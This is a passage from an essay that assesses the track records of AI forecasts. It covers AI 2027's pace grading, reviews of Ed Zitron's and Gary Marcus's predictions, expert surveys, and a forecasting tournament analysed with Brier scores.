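Many of the misses were reasonable predictions made too early. In 2018 the editors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. This hadn't happened a year later, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The editors still count the forecast as a miss, and rightly so, because they chose the deadline. In other cases they identified the trend correctly but named the wrong company.

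In an analysis of the forecasts up to 2024, those about what companies would do scored highest (75% with half credit), and those about geopolitics and investment scored lowest (38% each). Geopolitics and investment had only four forecasts each, so changing one verdict from miss to hit would raise that category's score by 25 percentage points.

They also gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or check their calibration. They say most of the events they predicted were unlikely. A 57% record would be remarkable if each event had a 20% chance, but ordinary if each had a 60% chance.

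The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress from 2025 to 2027 in which AI fully automates programming and then surpasses people, both within 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures the pace of progress instead of counting correct predictions. A pace of 1 means that events kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. The group estimated an overall pace of about 0.65 for 2025. At that rate, a development that the scenario places twelve months ahead takes about eighteen months.

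The average hides large differences between predictions. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of how well AI systems fix real software problems, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached only 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion forecast.

The result also depends on the method of averaging. The group preferred to average within categories first, which gave figures between 58% and 66%. The fifteen individual predictions had a higher mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concerned compute, which mostly grew on schedule. The group reasonably argues that compute is less central than what AI can do with it, but forecasters can avoid suspicion by announcing the averaging rule along with their forecasts.

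For one of the fifteen, the grade depends on what counts as the original prediction. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the length of programming task that AI can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time the task takes a person. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as the AI Futures Project's forecasting model predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as the project's published graph showed, which contained an error. Accuracy should be graded against the graph, since that is what readers saw. The model is better evidence of whether the forecast's reasoning was sound.

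The group judged most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 to be on pace, including its prediction that AI assistants for everyday errands would struggle to become popular. This is weaker evidence, because such descriptions leave a lot to the grader's judgment. Some were also very easy to get right. The group admits that its account of how companies train their models was already true when it published the scenario.

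Its expected dates for powerful AI moved later during 2025, so its forecasters seem to have learned from the results. Armstrong and colleagues doubted that Kurzweil had done so. The 65% figure covers only 2025 and doesn't include the rapid advances of 2026.

### A sceptic of the AI business

In 2026, Luu reviewed the predictions of Ed Zitron, a writer who predicts that the AI industry will collapse and the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had come across. Luu had seen a list of Zitron's failed predictions on a forum for AI enthusiasts and worried that its compiler had picked them unfairly. He asked ChatGPT for a list without telling it to favour right or wrong predictions, then read the linked posts and rejected some of ChatGPT's interpretations.

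Luu concluded that Zitron had been wrong on nearly everything that could be checked. In November 2024, for example, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Zitron also wrote that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini app was so unrealistic that Google's chief executive should lose his job. The app later reached 750 million users.

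Most of these predictions are about businesses, but Zitron also made a claim about the method. He argued in 2024 that language models had stopped getting better at avoiding false statements, and that this would keep their abilities at roughly their 2024 level. Luu thinks this claim was unreasonable even then. He had pointed out that year that a programmer could make a model's code much more reliable by running the model in a loop until the code passed its tests, so an error in the first attempt did not have to end up in the final product.

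Zitron wrote that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, but his critics often misquote him as predicting that it would collapse within two years. OpenAI raised the money, so Luu didn't count the prediction as a failure. He didn't count it as a success either, because a company that loses money has hardly any other options.

Leaving out near-certainties can look like a way of lowering someone's score, but there is a good reason for it. Take a forecaster who is 99% sure of ten things that turn out to be false. Each earns a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible. If the same forecaster adds 90 truisms, also at 99%, the average falls to

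(10 × 0.9801 + 90 × 0.0001)/100 ≈ 0.10

which is much better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. The truisms have hidden ten disastrous forecasts.

Luu's review has limits. He was the only human grader, he knew whose predictions he was judging, and he plainly finds Zitron exasperating. He reads some of Zitron's insults as a stated confidence of 99.9999% or more, though Zitron never gave a number, which is the same mistake as turning Minsky and Papert's "sterile" into a probability. But Luu disclosed his investments, expected his review to contain errors, and thought a team of independent raters would grade better. He had also been just as hard on optimists. He compared Zitron's reasoning to Kurzweil's because both kept postponing the date when a prediction failed.

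### Gary Marcus on deep learning

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and former director of Uber's AI laboratory, is a better test case for predictions about methods. He has argued for years that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, is not enough by itself. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, Dave Goldblatt (2026) tried to grade his claims systematically. He scored 2,218 testable claims from 474 of Marcus's blog posts against the evidence available on 2 March 2026. Marcus did best on specific technical criticisms.

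Language models gave all the verdicts, and no person checked them. Goldblatt ran the analysis with both Claude and ChatGPT and combined the results. In a discussion on frontpage, he said that the two agreed on the clearest groups of claims and disagreed on borderline ones. He also acknowledged that it is circular to have language models judge claims about language models, and invited readers to check the data. Agreement between the two models is less reassuring than agreement between two independent people, because such models learn from much of the same text.

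Counting each claim separately can also hide an important mistake. Suppose a critic writes 90 times that language models make factual errors and 10 times that they have no future. If the errors are real but the method succeeds, the critic scores 90% despite being wrong about the method's future, which is all a funder needed to know. One participant in the discussion suggested grading chains of claims instead, so that a true statement earns less when its author uses it to support a false conclusion.

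According to another participant, the dataset lists Marcus's prediction of an impending crash as wrong. But in early November 2026, after share prices fell steeply, Marcus wrote in *Marcus on AI* that the generative AI bubble "may finally have popped". If he is right, anyone who repeats the grading in 2027 will have to reverse the verdict on any crash prediction that had no deadline. A crash would still be weak evidence about deep learning, since investors can overpay for a method that works.

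Since no person has checked Goldblatt's verdicts, it is worth grading two of Marcus's claims by hand.

In January 2020 Gary Marcus published a list of easy questions that GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, got wrong. He called the failures "a clear sign that it is time to consider investing in different approaches". According to the forum post *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, two years later GPT-3, a much larger model of the same type, could answer most of the questions correctly. Marcus then wrote 15 new questions.

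Taken literally, his conclusion was only advice about money, but his argument depended on the failures being a sign that the approach was flawed, and more of the same approach removed most of them. Doubting GPT-2 in 2020 was reasonable, but it was less reasonable to judge the approach by a single model, because OpenAI had released GPT-2 in several sizes and he could have checked whether the larger ones failed less often. To be even-handed, he also needed to put the same questions to a system of the type he preferred.

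Gary Marcus's most famous claim is the title of his March 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. That year he offered to bet the blogger Scott Alexander that GPT-4, then unreleased, would still fail at many questions about physical events, time and causes. Alexander declined because he expected that too, as Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* explains.

A prediction that both sides share cannot settle their dispute. If someone who believes deep learning is hitting a wall and someone who doesn't both give an outcome a 95% chance, observing it should change neither person's mind, because the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1. If the first gives it 80% and the second 20%, observing it multiplies the odds in favour of the first person's view by four. Marcus therefore earns very little credit for predicting GPT-4's mistakes, since people who disagreed with him expected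 them too.

In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024), Marcus judged that his essay had held up and wrote that he would raise the same concerns again. The "wall" in the essay's title can be read in two ways, which makes the title a poor prediction whichever one he intended. He was right if it means that some old faults persist, though few people disagreed with that, and wrong if it means that progress would soon become very slow, as the best models' rapid gains on ARC-AGI-2 show.

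Gary Marcus was much clearer with Elon Musk, who had suggested that human-level AI might arrive before 2029. According to the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Gary Marcus* page, Marcus offered a bet and named five things he thought AI would not be able to do by then. If AI did them, he would admit he was wrong.

### Surveys of experts

All these gradings depend on which predictions somebody chose to collect. A survey avoids that by asking everyone in a group the same question before the answer is known. The earliest such survey about human-level AI dates from 1972, when Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence.

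According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints somewhat different figures. It labels them as percentages, but they add up to only 62, so they make more sense as numbers of people. If so, 18 of the 62 who answered (29%) chose 20 years or less, 19 (31%) chose 20 to 50 years, and 25 (40%) chose more than 50, which is close to Muehlhauser's version.

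Human-level AI had not arrived by 1992 or by 2022, so more than half of the scientists polled were too optimistic. But about three-quarters of them expected it to take over 20 years, at a time when journalists were quoting forecasts of three to eight years, so the famous optimists were evidently not typical of their field. The poll didn't record how sure anyone was, and "more than 50 years" is a safe answer because it has no end date.

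Muehlhauser knew of no other survey of this kind until 2005. In 2006, the organisers of a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said never.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom got much more optimistic answers in 2012 and 2013. They asked when there would be a 50% chance of a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and the median answer was 2040. Experts had not necessarily changed their minds in six years, since "most jobs" is an easier standard than every aspect of intelligence.

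In a survey, no collector chooses which predictions to include, but the people who receive it still choose whether to reply. Only 170 of the 549 people Müller and Bostrom invited did so. The response rate was 65% at conferences devoted to artificial general intelligence, whose participants are committed to building it, and 10% in the Greek association for AI researchers. The median date among the most cited authors in AI was 2050, ten years later than the median for all respondents.

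### Forecasting tournaments

Tournaments go further than surveys by asking for probabilities on many questions with fixed deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute describes one in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. From June to October 2022, it had 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions of many kinds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

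Both groups underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the chances they had given to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students.

| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
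|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Olympiad result alone would not discredit anyone, because about one in 43 events given a 2.3% chance should happen. All four results together are harder to excuse. If they were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would occur, and the experts' about 1 in 500. They weren't independent, since a general improvement in language models would raise all four scores. The superforecasters probably made one large mistake about how fast such models would improve, which affected all four forecasts.

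The superforecasters and the experts have similar Brier scores on the Olympiad question, (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84, although the experts considered the event nearly four times as likely. That ratio could matter a lot to someone deciding whether to prepare for an unlikely event.

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on clean energy, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Over all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, so the experts' better results on AI don't show that they are generally better forecasters.

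Neither group's members beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but even it did not beat extending the trend. Someone who wants credit for predicting the fate of an AI method should therefore do better than extending the current trend.

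The institute also checked whether people's short-run accuracy correlated with their views about the dangers of the coming century. The correlations were all close to zero. This limits how far a good record of forecasting next year's benchmarks can justify trusting a person's views on where AI will end up.

Scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare, even when the forecasts come with probabilities. Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from thousands of people, reported an average Brier score of 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, only slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But even a forecaster who correctly gives an event a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the website's score could come from mediocre forecasts on easy questions or excellent forecasts on hard ones. For the same reason, Kurzweil's 42% and the State of AI Report's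 57% don't show which of them forecast better.

### Which approach will win

Most questions in these surveys and tournaments are about when something will happen or how high a score will go. A person can answer them well without any view on methods. In 2022, for example, someone could forecast scores on mathematics tests by extending the trend, without knowing whether the winning system would be a neural network.

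Müller and Bostrom asked respondents which methods might contribute the most to a machine able to do most human jobs, and let them choose as many as they liked.

| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods nobody yet knows | 32.5% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |

Müller and Bostrom asked the question in late 2012 and early 2013, around the time a neural network won the ImageNet contest. Respondents chose neural networks over logic by almost two to one, a preference that looks good now. But more of them chose cognitive science than neural networks, and we can't tell from the published figures how many chose neural networks, hardware and data together, the combination behind today's leading systems. Because people could tick several boxes and "might contribute" is such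 a weak claim, hardly anyone's answer could turn out to be wrong. Müller and Bostrom included the question partly to make people think before giving a date, and did not consider the specific options very important.

Predictions about methods are also hard to grade because successful systems tend to combine several methods. MIT Technology Review's *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* (2018) describes a critique in which Marcus listed ten obstacles for deep learning, including its need for large amounts of data, and warned that inflated hopes could lead to another AI winter. According to a summary on the website traeai, he later defended himself by saying that he had called for adding symbolic methods to deep learning, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, supports his position. Such an agent relies heavily on a neural network, but it also runs ordinary programs and uses their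 exact results.

One participant in the frontpage discussion thought that a language model surrounded by such tools is precisely the hybrid Marcus had asked for, but another thought that engineers add the tools to make up for the model's faults. Marcus deserves credit if he meant that neural networks would become more useful with access to ordinary software, but less if he meant that people would have to build in symbolic reasoning by hand, since these networks write many of the programs they run.

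A forecaster could avoid the argument by fixing the test in advance, for example by asking, "On 1 January 2030, will the best system on a named set of problems lose more than ten points when engineers remove its access to code and other tools?" People who think neural networks are enough by themselves should give this a low probability, and people who favour hybrids should give it a high one.

Even well-written questions of this type would take decades to produce a track record. On a rough count, the contest between neural networks and symbolic AI has changed direction three times, in the late 1960s, in the 1980s and after 2012. Someone who tossed a coin each time would have had a one in eight chance of calling all three correctly, so among a thousand such commentators, about 125 would now have perfect records.
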